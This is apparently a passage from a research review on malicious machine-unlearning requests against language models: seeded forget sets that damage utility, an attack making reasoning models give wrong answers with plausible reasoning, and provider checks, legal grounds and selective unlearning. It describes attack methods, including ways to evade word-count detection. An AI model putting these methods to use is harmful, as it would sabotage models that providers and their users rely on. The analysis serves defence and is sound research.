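
### What unlearning had already cost

Unlearning 5% of TOFU with GD lowered Llama's clean utility from 0.940 to 0.706 without any attack. With the seeded request, clean utility was 0.708, so all of the loss came from the unlearning itself.

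The next table splits the loss of trigger utility in the same way. The third column is the drop from the original model to the model after an honest request, and the fourth is the further drop that the added words caused.

| Setting | Before unlearning | Lost to unlearning itself | Lost to the added words | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, Llama, GD | 0.926 | 0.243 | 0.523 | 0.160 |
| TOFU 10%, Llama, NPO | 0.926 | 0.194 | 0.515 | 0.217 |
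| TOFU 10%, Llama, IDK | 0.926 | 0.430 | 0.332 | 0.164 |
| TOFU 10%, Mistral, GD | 0.658 | 0.253 | 0.349 | 0.056 |
| TOFU 10%, Mistral, NPO | 0.658 | 0.102 | 0.544 | 0.012 |
| TOFU 10%, Mistral, IDK | 0.658 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.192 |
| RWKU, Llama, GD | 0.775 | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.415 |
| RWKU, Llama, NPO | 0.775 | 0.325 | 0.068 | 0.382 |
| RWKU, Mistral, GD | 0.812 | 0.223 | 0.300 | 0.289 |
| RWKU, Mistral, NPO | 0.812 | 0.276 | 0.144 | 0.392 |

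In three of the ten rows, unlearning itself did more damage than the attack. The most extreme case is Llama with NPO on RWKU, where an untampered request to forget one celebrity removed more than 40% of the model's score on questions about a different celebrity, and seeding the request added little to that. A provider would have good reason not to release a model this damaged, even if nobody had tampered with the request.

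Some of what the models lost in unlearning on TOFU was a newly learned skill, which is easier to disturb than knowledge from the original training. Both models had memorised the invented authors during fine-tuning, and before unlearning they reproduced answers about the retained ones almost perfectly. Mistral also started with a score of only 0.358 on real authors, so that score had little room to fall.

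### How far the averages hold

Results varied widely across five runs of the same experiment. For Llama with GD at 5%, the average trigger utility after a seeded request was 0.236, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread between runs, was 0.270. That is a large spread, because it exceeds the average and no score can be below zero. For example, four runs at about 0.12 and one at about 0.72 would produce these figures. In that case, the attack would have ruined four models and left the fifth as good as after an honest request.

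The spread varies a good deal from one setting to another:

| Setting | Trigger utility, honest | Trigger utility, seeded | Standard deviation, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD, 5% | 0.662 | 0.236 | 0.270 |
| Llama, GD, 10% | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| Llama, NPO, 5% | 0.741 | 0.552 | 0.056 |
| Llama, NPO, 10% | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| Llama, IDK, 10% | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.030 |
| Mistral, GD, 5% | 0.462 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
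| Mistral, NPO, 10% | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

It is still fairly certain that the attack does harm. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five gives a rough error for each average, and the fall in trigger utility is more than three times that error in all twelve settings. This calculation overstates the evidence for harm, because Ren and colleagues published the spread only for seeded requests and the honest runs must vary too. But all twelve differences are in the same direction, and some are too large for any plausible spread to explain.

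The size of the harm is much less certain, especially for GD. The figure of 0.236 is not a reliable estimate of the trigger utility a provider should expect. A provider whose model tested healthy after one unlearning run would also know little about what the same request might do on a second run. RWKU has no published spread, so the smallest effect there, a fall of 0.068 for Llama with NPO, may be noise.

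No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), a paper on unlearning without a submitted forget set, reviews the known attacks that use erasure requests. It cites only Ren and colleagues for the finding that common words can set off unlearning behaviour in language models.

### Where the other metrics disagree

Ren and colleagues report two other scores on TOFU and describe the conclusions from them as highly consistent with those from ROUGE-L recall. This is broadly true for GD and NPO but not for IDK.

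The probability score measures how likely the model is to produce the correct answer a to a question q, adjusted for the length of the answer:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. With NPO at 10%, seeding lowered this score on trigger prompts from 0.580 to 0.215 for Llama and from 0.568 to 0.216 for Mistral. With IDK at 10%, it went only from 0.594 to 0.561 for Llama and from 0.598 to 0.566 for Mistral. At 5% the changes with IDK were just as small. Recall on the same prompts had fallen by 45% to 67%.

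The two results can both be right, because a refusal needs only a small change at the start of the answer. Imagine a ten-word answer in which the model gives each word a probability of 0.6, so that the score is 0.6. Now let "please" lower the probability of the first word to 0.35 and raise the first word of a refusal to 0.4. The score becomes

$$(0.35 \times 0.6^{9})^{1/10} \approx 0.57$$

which is a loss of about 5%. Yet a model that always writes the likeliest word will now begin with the refusal, and recall drops to nearly nothing. This would mean that IDK leaves the answer intact inside the model and that "please" merely diverts the model from giving it. The user is no better off, but the damage might be easier to undo than a real loss of knowledge.

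The second score, the truth ratio, compares the probability of a reworded correct answer with the probability of similar false answers. A higher value means the correct answer is more probable relative to the false ones. The ratio barely changed for IDK. For Mistral with NPO at 10%, it fell by only 10% (from 0.667 to 0.597), while recall fell by 98%. That model's probabilities still favored correct answers almost as strongly as before, even though it generated almost none of them.

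The probability row for Llama with GD at 5% and no attack is best left out of these comparisons because it was probably copied from the truth-ratio table by mistake. The published figures are identical in both tables, including a forget score of 0.340, while the other GD rows for probability have a forget score of 0.000.

Recall leaves out much of what users care about. A fluent falsehood, a refusal and gibberish can all score close to zero, although the falsehood is the most dangerous because the user may believe it. TOFU and RWKU mostly ask for single facts, so the results do not show whether "please" would also spoil a translation, a piece of code or an argument in several steps. They also do not extend to the much larger models that providers offer to the public in 2026.

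### An attack on models that reason

More recently, in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They aimed to make a model answer chosen questions wrongly and support each wrong answer with steps that look convincing. Such an error is harder to spot than a refusal, because a user who checks the steps finds that they lead to the answer.

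The attack has two forms. In exact unlearning, the attacker changes no text and only chooses which genuine training examples to have removed. In adversarial unlearning, the attacker adds a string of 20 tokens to every item in the forget set. In both forms, the attacker calculates how training the model directly on the desired wrong answers and false reasoning would change its parameters. The attacker then looks for a forget set whose items, when unlearned, would have a combined effect in the same direction. In the adversarial form, a search procedure tries replacements for the added tokens until the two directions agree as closely as possible.

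Reasoning traces are long, so the push towards any one false argument is weak because it is spread over many words. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term that concentrates on a few influential words. To make the model judge a negative review as positive, the term favours words such as "excellent" and discourages words that lead towards the true answer. In their example, the attacked model justifies the wrong verdict by citing the word "superior" from the review.

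The main test used two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled as positive or negative. It applied plain gradient ascent to 1% to 5% of the training data. The 20 target examples were ones the model had classified correctly, and an attack counted as a success only if the new answer was wrong and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the reasoning to be coherent with it. At 5%, the adversarial form succeeded three times as often as a random string of the same length. It also did better than the exact form throughout. A variation of the attack degraded the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model while its final answers stayed as good as before. Reasoning quality, again measured by ROUGE-L recall, fell by 40% when the model forgot 2% of its data and by 70% when it forgot 10%.

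In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked ordinary language models on TOFU. With RMU as the unlearning method, Mistral 7B lost nearly all of its ability to answer the targeted questions. It lost about 38% when they removed randomly chosen data instead, so unlearning can do considerable harm even without an attacker.

An attacker normally has no access to the provider's model or its training data, so Chen and colleagues prepared a request with a different model and a collection of Twitter posts, then used it against a model trained on SST-2. The attack also worked on this second model. On a scale where the highest success rate equals 1, it scored between 0.85 and 0.94 for the pairs of models they single out, but the absolute success rates can't be determined from these figures.

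This work shows that a request can also target particular answers, and can corrupt reasoning as well as recall. It does not measure the kind of damage that "please" caused, because all the scores come from the targeted data, and 20 examples are few. An unrelated user might notice nothing. The attack is also much harder to carry out than adding polite words to a document. The requester needs a substitute model, a good deal of computing, and the right to have a noticeable share of the training data removed. The strings that such searches produce often look like nonsense, which a provider could spot more easily than "Could you please tell me". Chen and colleagues write that nobody had studied malicious unlearning requests against language models before, although the paper by Ren and colleagues had appeared in 2025. Nobody has compared the two attacks on the same model.

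### Shared passages

The closest evidence on requests seeded with shared passages comes from a benchmark with no attacker. For *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another twelve of its own. They then made Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) forget one document. Sixty of the 72 professors in that document also appear in the other four, so a model retrained without it would still have the facts about those 60.

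They compared nine methods with such a retrained model. The table shows four of the methods, with the percentage of the reference answers that each model reproduced (ROUGE-L). The last column is an average over six general benchmarks.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts shared with other documents | Facts only in the other documents | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
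| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| GD | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |

Every method failed to remove much of what it should have forgotten and also lost much of the knowledge it should have kept. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run as soon as the score on facts from the other documents dropped below 70, so some loss on those facts is built into the design. The difference between shared facts and facts that never appeared in the forget set is more informative. Relative to the retrained model, GD lost 35% on shared facts and 25% on the others, and plain gradient ascent lost 48% and 38%. Appearing in the forgotten document made a fact more vulnerable, even though four other documents in the retain set still supported it.

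A software licence in a seeded request could suffer more or less damage than the shared facts in these profiles. Thousands of copies in the original training data might protect it better than four documents do. But *DUSK* kept all the remaining copies of the shared facts in its retain set, while a provider's small retain sample might contain no copy of the licence. The shared facts in *DUSK* are also worded differently in each document, whereas a licence is the same everywhere, so unlearning one copy acts directly on the wording of all the others. The benchmark results are evidence that damage to shared passages is likely, but they can't be used to estimate how large it would be for a licence.

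### General benchmarks

In the attack experiments, Ren and colleagues also did not run a general benchmark such as MMLU, the test of school and university subjects, on a model after a seeded request. Researchers have run such benchmarks after ordinary unlearning, and the results vary widely. In *DUSK*, the average over six benchmarks, including MMLU, fell by between 1% and 12%. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) reports MMLU accuracy of 0.21 after GD on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted documents, and 0.000 after plain gradient ascent. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so both models had lost the ability to take the test. The harm evidently depends heavily on the material and on how hard the provider trains, and a seeded request adds to whatever harm the provider's settings have already done.

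An unmodified benchmark would probably miss the added harm, because exam questions seldom contain trigger words such as "please". *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) added terms from the forget set to MMLU questions by replacing one or more wrong options with randomly chosen keywords. A question on abstract algebra might then offer "Mpro", a term from the biology papers that the model had to forget, among its numerical answers. Existing methods did much worse on the mixed questions in *BLUR* than on the original benchmarks, and simple ones such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods. Nobody has yet done the same with the common words of a seeded request.

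Multiple-choice tests are a weak measure of this damage. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that multiple-choice MMLU does not fully capture how much models forget beyond the target under NPO and similar methods, and recommends questions that the model must answer in its own words. The recall scores of Ren and colleagues are better in this respect, though narrow. Ko et al. (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated new test questions, some close to the forgotten content and some far from it. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. The procedure searches for failures, so this figure does not estimate how often everyday prompts would fail. But it shows that unlearning honest requests can leave large gaps that fixed benchmarks miss. Comparing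 honest and seeded requests on such a benchmark would miss these gaps in both models.

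## Checking the submitted text

In the experiments described so far, the provider unlearned whatever the requester sent. A provider can check the text first, and rejecting a bad request takes much less work than repairing a damaged model. Researchers first studied such checks on image classifiers, before anyone had published a seeded request against a language model.

### Matching the request to the training data

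The idea of mixing extra material into a request goes back at least to 2023. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, considered a company that hosts an image classifier and unlearns pictures on request. Their attacker can see the classifier's output but not its parameters. In the simplest attack, the requester blends each picture with one of another kind:

$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, x_b$$

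Here x is the requester's own picture (an airplane, say), $x_b$ is a picture of something else (a cat), and λ sets how much of each goes into the blend. The requester gives the blend whatever label the classifier predicts for it, so the label looks normal. When the company unlearns the blended airplanes, the classifier may get worse at recognising cats.

The effect was modest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, unlearning 2,000 half-and-half blends lowered accuracy on cats by 8.1 points more than an honest request did. With 400 blends the extra drop was 1.4 points, and on two other picture collections there was none. Hu and colleagues got much larger effects by altering each picture until it lay near the border between two of the classifier's categories. After the company unlearned 400 airplanes altered this way, the classifier recognised about 30% of airplanes, compared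 with 82% after an honest request.

Mixing in ordinary material was a weak attack on classifiers but a strong one in the language-model experiments. This may be because a cat blended into another image is only faintly visible, whereas an added "please" is a complete word, exactly as other users type it.

A year later, Huang and colleagues searched directly for the most damaging alterations. Their attacker starts with genuine training pictures, simulates the provider's unlearning run and measures how much worse the model becomes on the pictures it isn't meant to forget. The attacker then works out which pixel changes would increase that damage, makes them and repeats the process. The altered pictures look almost the same as the originals.

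They tested this on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, with unlearning by gradient ascent. An attacker with full access can compute the best changes from the model's parameters, while one with query access has to estimate them from the model's errors. The table gives the accuracy lost on the remaining training pictures, in percentage points, averaged over five random forget sets of each size.

| Pictures in the request | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, query access | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, query access |
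|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

After an honest request of the same size, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 98% to 99% of the remaining training pictures correctly, so a loss of 90 points makes it useless. Losses varied much more for ten ImageNet pictures, with an average of 32 points and a worst case of 71. All these figures favour the attacker, because the experimenters searched over the attack's settings and kept the best result. For query access on CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives a loss of up to 89.6 points, but the largest loss in its detailed results is 42.

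The attacker did not need to know exactly which algorithm the provider used, and adding a retain loss barely reduced the damage. Access to the model mattered more. When the attacker prepared the pictures on a separately trained classifier, the provider's model lost 48 points on average after a request of ten pictures, but only 4 after a request of 100.

Huang and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain how such small changes can do so much harm. Suppose that training just adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label y, which is +1 or −1. The provider unlearns an example by subtracting its term, and with genuine examples this gives exactly the model that retraining would give. Now suppose that the requester submits $x_i + \delta_i$ in place of each genuine example $x_i$. The subtraction leaves

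$$h' = \sum_{i \in \text{retain}} y_i x_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in \text{forget}} y_i \delta_i$$

The first sum is the correctly unlearned model. The second contains only the requester's changes, which were never in the training data and so had no effect on the model to remove. For examples with very many features, a request of the order of $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ examples can provably make the classifier get every remaining example wrong, where n is the number of training examples and ε is the maximum length of each change.

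The same reasoning helps explain a seeded request, although a language model is not a sum of its documents. The private facts were in the training data, but the extra copies of "please" were not in the requester's original document, so they correspond to δ. A provider able to compare the submission with the original could see them.

#### Why similarity checks fail

A provider that cannot keep all its training pictures might keep fingerprints of them instead. A fingerprint could be a perceptual hash, which is a short code designed to be similar for similar pictures, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. The provider would reject any submission whose fingerprint is too far from every stored one. It would have to allow some difference, because an honest person's copy may have changed slightly, for instance when a phone or website compressed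 it.

Huang and colleagues tested four hashes and one embedding on requests of 100 pictures, with re-compressed copies standing in for honest requests. They scored each check by how often it placed a random hostile picture further from the originals than a random honest one. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker could change the pictures freely, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker limited the size of the changes, which weakened the attack only slightly, the scores often fell well below 0.5. The hostile pictures were then closer to the originals than the honest copies were, so any limit strict enough to stop them would also have rejected honest requests. The embedding went from one of the best checks to the worst. Comparing the pixels with full stored copies also failed.

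Text would probably pose the same problem, although nobody has tested it. The seeding in the TOFU experiments added only about 2% to the text, and an honest author could easily submit a later draft, or a copy without headings, that differs from the provider's version by more than that.

#### Unlearning the provider's own copy

Huang and colleagues propose using the submission only as a search query. The provider finds the closest matches in its stored training data and unlearns those, so the requester's alterations never reach the unlearning algorithm. For a language model, this would exclude every "please" a requester had added to a document after the provider collected it. It is the only check in this section that would stop such seeding without having to detect it.

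Checking that the submitted examples are genuine still leaves the requester free to choose which ones to have removed. The same experiment drew 3,000 random sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training data and unlearned each with gradient ascent. With ten pictures, the most damaging set left the model with an error of 30.9% on the remaining training data, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. The gap was serious only for small sets. Exact retraining does not close it completely, because losing some examples harms the model more than losing others, and with retraining, larger requests do slightly more harm. One form of the attack on reasoning models by Chen and colleagues only selects genuine examples, which suggests that language models have the same weakness.

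For text, checking a request against the stored copy has two further problems. An author could publish a seeded document before the provider collects its training data, and the stored copy would then contain the added words. The original document may also contain shared text, such as a software licence at the end of a blog post, which would still enter the forget set. Searching the training data could at least show how many other documents contain the same passage, which the provider needs to know before deciding what to leave out.

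The method also requires the provider to keep a searchable copy of its training data. Hu and colleagues assume that a company hosting someone else's model would not have one, because people may not want the company to store their data and because data-protection law restricts it. A company that developed its own model is more likely to have the data, but after unlearning it would have to delete the requester's document from that copy too.

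A provider that has thrown away its training data could try membership inference, which uses statistical tests to guess from a model's behaviour whether a text was in that data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, cite earlier research that found these tests to be little better than chance on language models' pre-training data. The provider therefore has no reliable way to confirm that a document was in its training data.

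### Looking for abnormal text

A provider could also check the text itself for signs of tampering. Ren and colleagues tested a filter borrowed from work on poisoned training data. It ranks the items in the forget set by loss, the model's error in predicting them, and discards those with the highest loss, on the theory that tampered text is harder to predict. They discarded 33% of the items, the same proportion that the attacker had reworded.

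The table compares trigger utility, averaged over GD, NPO and IDK, for models that forgot 10% of TOFU. The averages in the first two columns come from the separate results for each method.

| Model | Honest request | Seeded, no filter | Seeded, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.637 | 0.180 | 0.336 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.087 | 0.181 |

The filter recovered about a third of the lost performance on Llama and a quarter on Mistral. These gains may overstate how well it found the seeded items, because discarding a third of the 400 question-answer pairs left about 268, and smaller requests did less harm even without a filter. When the models forgot 5% of TOFU (200 pairs) with no filter, average trigger utility after seeding was 0.381 for Llama and 0.206 for Mistral, slightly better than with the filter on the 400 pairs. A filter that discarded items at random might have done about as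 well.

The filter probably fails because the added words are not unusual to the model, which handled polite questions almost as well as others before unlearning. Even a filter that discarded exactly the seeded items would have left a third of the requester's information in the model, because each reworded question is still about a private fact.

#### Counting words

Seeding is more obvious in word counts. Suppose a request contains 400 question-answer pairs of about 50 words each, or 20,000 words, and ordinary text contains "please" once in every 10,000 words. The provider would expect the word to appear about twice. If word counts vary at random, their standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count, so about 1.4 here. An attacker who adds "please" to 132 questions raises the count to 134, more than 90 standard deviations above the expected count.

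The comparison has to use similar text, because people say "please" more often when they ask for things than when they write reports. If one ordinary question in twenty contains "please", about 20 in an unseeded set of 400 would contain it, and 132 would still be more than six times that number. The check takes little compute and needs neither the training data nor the model.

Comparing word counts with ordinary rates works less well on short documents. Three uses of "please" in a 300-word letter of complaint are 100 times the ordinary rate, but they don't show that the letter was seeded. Words also cluster by subject and style, so real documents vary more than the random variation assumed above. A recipe, for example, may have "then" in every other sentence. A provider that compared every common word in every request would have to set a high threshold to avoid flagging honest people.

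An attacker could get around that threshold by spreading the additions over many words, for example by dividing the same 132 additions among 44 words that each normally appear once in 1,000 words.

| Seeding | Normal count of each word | Count after seeding | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" added 132 times | 2 | 134 | 93 |
| 44 common words added 3 times each | 20 | 23 | 0.7 |

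No single word now stands out. If the provider added up the counts for all 44 words, it would get 1,012 instead of the expected 880, an excess of more than four standard deviations. But it would have to know which 44 of the thousands of common words to include.

Spreading the additions over 44 common words also weakens the attack, because each word appears in only three extra pairs, fewer than an author's name does. But a typical prompt is much more likely to contain at least one of those words than to contain "please". It is unknown which effect would be larger, and apparently nobody has tested word counts as a check on erasure requests. Based on the arithmetic, counting would probably catch the published attack easily, so a provider has good reason to do it, but an attacker who knew about the check could adapt.

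The TOFU attack used only four templates, such as "Could you please tell me", so counting repeated phrases would easily reveal them when they recur dozens of times. An attacker could evade this check by using a language model to word each item differently.

### Asking what the model knows

An honest request can also do unexpected harm if it asks the model to forget things it never learned. People requesting erasure usually can't see what a model has memorised, so they are likely to list everything about themselves that they want gone. Kim and colleagues studied what happens when the list doesn't match what the model knows.

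In one experiment, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) was trained on TOFU with only ten of the question-answer pairs for each of 20 invented authors. Gradient ascent was then used to make the model forget these authors, with either a narrow or a broad request. The narrow request contained five of the ten learned pairs for each author, and the broad request added five that the model had never seen. Results were measured after 60 steps of unlearning. Before unlearning, the probability was above 0.99 on all three groups of facts, and recall on other invented authors was 0.991.

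| Measure | Narrow request | Broad request |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct answers, learned facts in the request | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Probability of correct answers, learned facts left out of the request | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Probability of correct answers, other invented authors | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE-L recall, other invented authors | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| ROUGE-L recall, real authors | 0.776 | 0.750 |

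The unseen facts hardly improved forgetting, but they sharply lowered the probability of correct answers about other authors. Recall differed much less, by about 0.03, so a user might not notice the difference. Both requests did serious damage, as expected from gradient ascent with no retain loss. The experiment also did not test adding facts the model knew, which would have separated the effect of unfamiliar facts from the effect of a longer list.

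Kim and colleagues do address that problem by looking at the updates themselves. For a small training step of size η, the rise in the model's loss on the retained authors is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\langle g_{\text{known}},\, g_{\text{retain}} \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\langle g_{\text{unseen}},\, g_{\text{retain}} \rangle \right)$$

where each g is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss on that group of facts as fast as possible. The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree, and the halves appear because the request contained equal numbers of known and unseen facts. Throughout unlearning, the term for unseen facts was much larger than the term for known ones. A likely explanation is that a memorised fact gives the update something specific to change. When the model has no memory of the fact, it produces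 the answer from its general ability to write about authors, so making the answer less likely damages that ability.

The size of the updates probably contributes too. Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on words that the model finds unlikely, so a fact it never learned gets an almost full-sized update from the first step. Repeated requests would cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning information that a model had already partly forgotten still produced large updates and avoidable harm. A provider should therefore keep a record of completed requests, or someone could do damage by sending the same one again.

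They found the same pattern in three larger forget sets, each generated in a different way. The model had never been taught 91%, 68% and 54% of the facts in these sets, and the loss on retained authors rose from 0.45 by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. Three sets are too few to establish an exact relationship, and the sets also differed in other ways.

*Confess What You Know* proposes building the forget set from the model's own answers, starting with only a person's name. One step of this procedure could also be used to check text that a requester submits. For each question, the provider samples five answers from the model, and a second model estimates how strongly each one contradicts the expected answer. If the average contradiction score reaches 0.7, the provider drops the item, because the model does not reliably give the expected answer.

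This check would protect against overlong lists submitted in good faith and against requests padded with invented facts, but it would do little against the two kinds of seeding. A question that contains "please" and asks about a real private fact would pass, because the model has learned the fact. A software licence would pass easily, because the model was trained on thousands of copies.

Dropping items can also leave private information in the model. In the experiment with the narrow request, forgetting five facts about a person did not spread to the other five learned facts, which were missing from the list. Their probability ended at 0.624, only slightly below the 0.658 for unrelated authors, which reflects general damage. If a provider drops an item because it wrongly decides that the model does not know the information, the model will probably still be able to reveal it to someone who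 asks in a different way.

### Legal grounds for checking or refusing

Data-protection law allows a provider to make these checks. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers personal data about the person making the request. It does not cover text that concerns no one in particular, such as the word "please" or a standard licence. A provider can therefore erase only the facts about the requester, without having to show that the requester acted in bad faith. Article 17 also has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for legal obligations that require the provider to keep the data.

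Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a provider with reasonable doubts about who is asking may request more information to confirm the person's identity. It may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a reasonable fee for it, but it must be able to prove that the request is one or the other. Guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator lists malicious requests made only to cause disruption as an example of manifestly unfounded ones. That would describe a seeded request, but the provider would have trouble proving it, because the document usually contains real personal data and an unusual number of polite questions is weak evidence of malice.

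A provider normally has one month to respond, and can take up to two more if the request is complex or the provider has received many. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell the person how to complain. Searching the training data and counting words should fit within that time. California's privacy law requires businesses to act only on requests they can verify.

In copyright, the main question is who owns the text, and there is a long record of false claims. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a notice asking a website or search engine to remove infringing material. The sender must declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages. The law does not cover unlearning, but an erasure request based on copyright would raise the same problem, because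 the provider would receive an ownership claim from a stranger.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the sampled requests, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and 28% had some feature that raised questions about their validity. Many of these were probably mistakes by automated systems, so the figures do not measure deliberate abuse.

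Other cases look deliberate. In 2023, Google sued a group that it accused of opening at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. According to Google, the group wanted to remove competitors' pages from search results. Nobody has documented an attempt to sabotage a public language model through an erasure request, but a business that would file false notices against a competitor's website might also file a false request against a competitor's model.

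Some false claimants also fake evidence. In 2022, Lumen, a research project that collects removal notices, described more than thirty thousand notices that relied on backdated copies. Someone would copy a news article onto a new website, date the copy earlier than the original, and then report the original as infringing. A provider that receives a copyright-based request should therefore not accept the date on a web page as proof of authorship. If it has kept its training data, it can check when it collected each copy, which is harder to fake.

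## Narrowing what the model is made to forget

A document can pass every check on its origin and ownership and still consist mostly of ordinary words. To avoid making the model forget all of them, the provider can apply the forget loss to only some of the words, or it can accept only a name instead of a document and write the forget set itself.

The first approach is called selective unlearning. It gives each word's term in the gradient ascent loss a weight $z_t$ between 0 and 1:

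$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary gradient ascent. A weight of 0 leaves the word out. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

### Choosing the words with outside help

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* uses two assistant models. One has trained on all the data, including the forget set, and the other only on the retain set. A word gets a weight of 1 if

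$$|\,p_{\text{full}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - p_{\text{retain}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,| > \gamma$$

where γ is a threshold, and otherwise it gets 0. A surname that appears only in the forget set is likely for the first assistant and unlikely for the second, while "was" is about equally likely for both. The assistants can be language models or n-gram models, which just count how often short sequences of words occur and need only about 20 MB of memory.

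To catch whole phrases, the method also includes the two words on either side of each selected word. But the published algorithm then drops the words after a selected word unless they qualify on their own, so it mainly adds the words before a private detail, which are often common.

The table compares the method with GD on MUSE-News, a set of BBC articles, and on 10% of TOFU. The MUSE scores measure how much knowledge remains in the model. The TOFU scores are truth ratios, where higher is better.

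| Model | Forgotten articles | Retained articles | Retained TOFU authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GD on every word | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| GD on words chosen by n-gram assistants | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| GD on words chosen by language-model assistants | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Selection helped a little with the retained articles, but the model still lost about two thirds of what it knew about them. GD on every word scored higher on world facts. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) also compares predictions made with and without access to the forget set, and offers either a hard threshold or graded weights.

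Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, divide the words in the forget set into unwanted and general ones. In one version, GPT-4 labels the words. In the other, DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, predicts each word while it is hidden, and the words it predicts correctly count as general.

They found that leaving general words out of the forget loss does not protect them. When a model forgot 5% of TOFU with ordinary NPO, its utility score fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When NPO was applied only to the words GPT-4 had labelled as unwanted, utility still fell by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting the general words. All words share the same parameters, so an update aimed at a name can also disrupt the model's predictions of the words around it.

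Zhou and colleagues therefore add a preservation loss, which trains the model on the general words in the ordinary way. They also replace NPO, because a model can make a word less likely by raising the scores of all the other words, which distorts its predictions in general. Their replacement acts on the score of the unwanted word itself:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(z^{\text{ref}} - z^{\theta})\big)$$

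Here $z^{\text{ref}}$ is the average score of the unwanted words in the original model, $z^{\theta}$ is their average score in the current model, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With both changes, the model kept most of its utility and forgot roughly as much as it did with the NPO variants.

### Choosing the words from the model's own predictions

Sending a private document to an outside model such as GPT-4 discloses it a second time. The provider can avoid this by using the predictions of the model it is about to change.

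Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next word. It is near zero when one word is almost certain and high when many words are plausible. For an answer of n words, the weight of word i is

$$\omega_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy at that position. The weights add up to n, so the total push stays the same and only its distribution among the words changes. A function word such as "the" usually fills a slot where the model has little doubt, so it gets a small weight.

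They tested the entropy weights on TOFU with models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, comparing them with GD that weights every word equally. On TOFU's statistical test against a retrained model, a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. When the smallest model forgot 10% of TOFU's authors, the p-value was about 0.002 with equal weights and 0.32 with entropy weights, and utility fell by 3.5% instead of 4.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model did not pass at 10% with either method, although entropy weights brought it much closer. NPO passed there but lost 6.3% of utility.

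*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) targets the words that the model predicts worst. It runs each forget-set text through the original model and records the probability the model gives to each actual next word. By default, it selects the half with the lowest probabilities as the part to forget. It skips the opening of each text, such as the question in a question-answer pair, because words there are hard to predict for lack of context.

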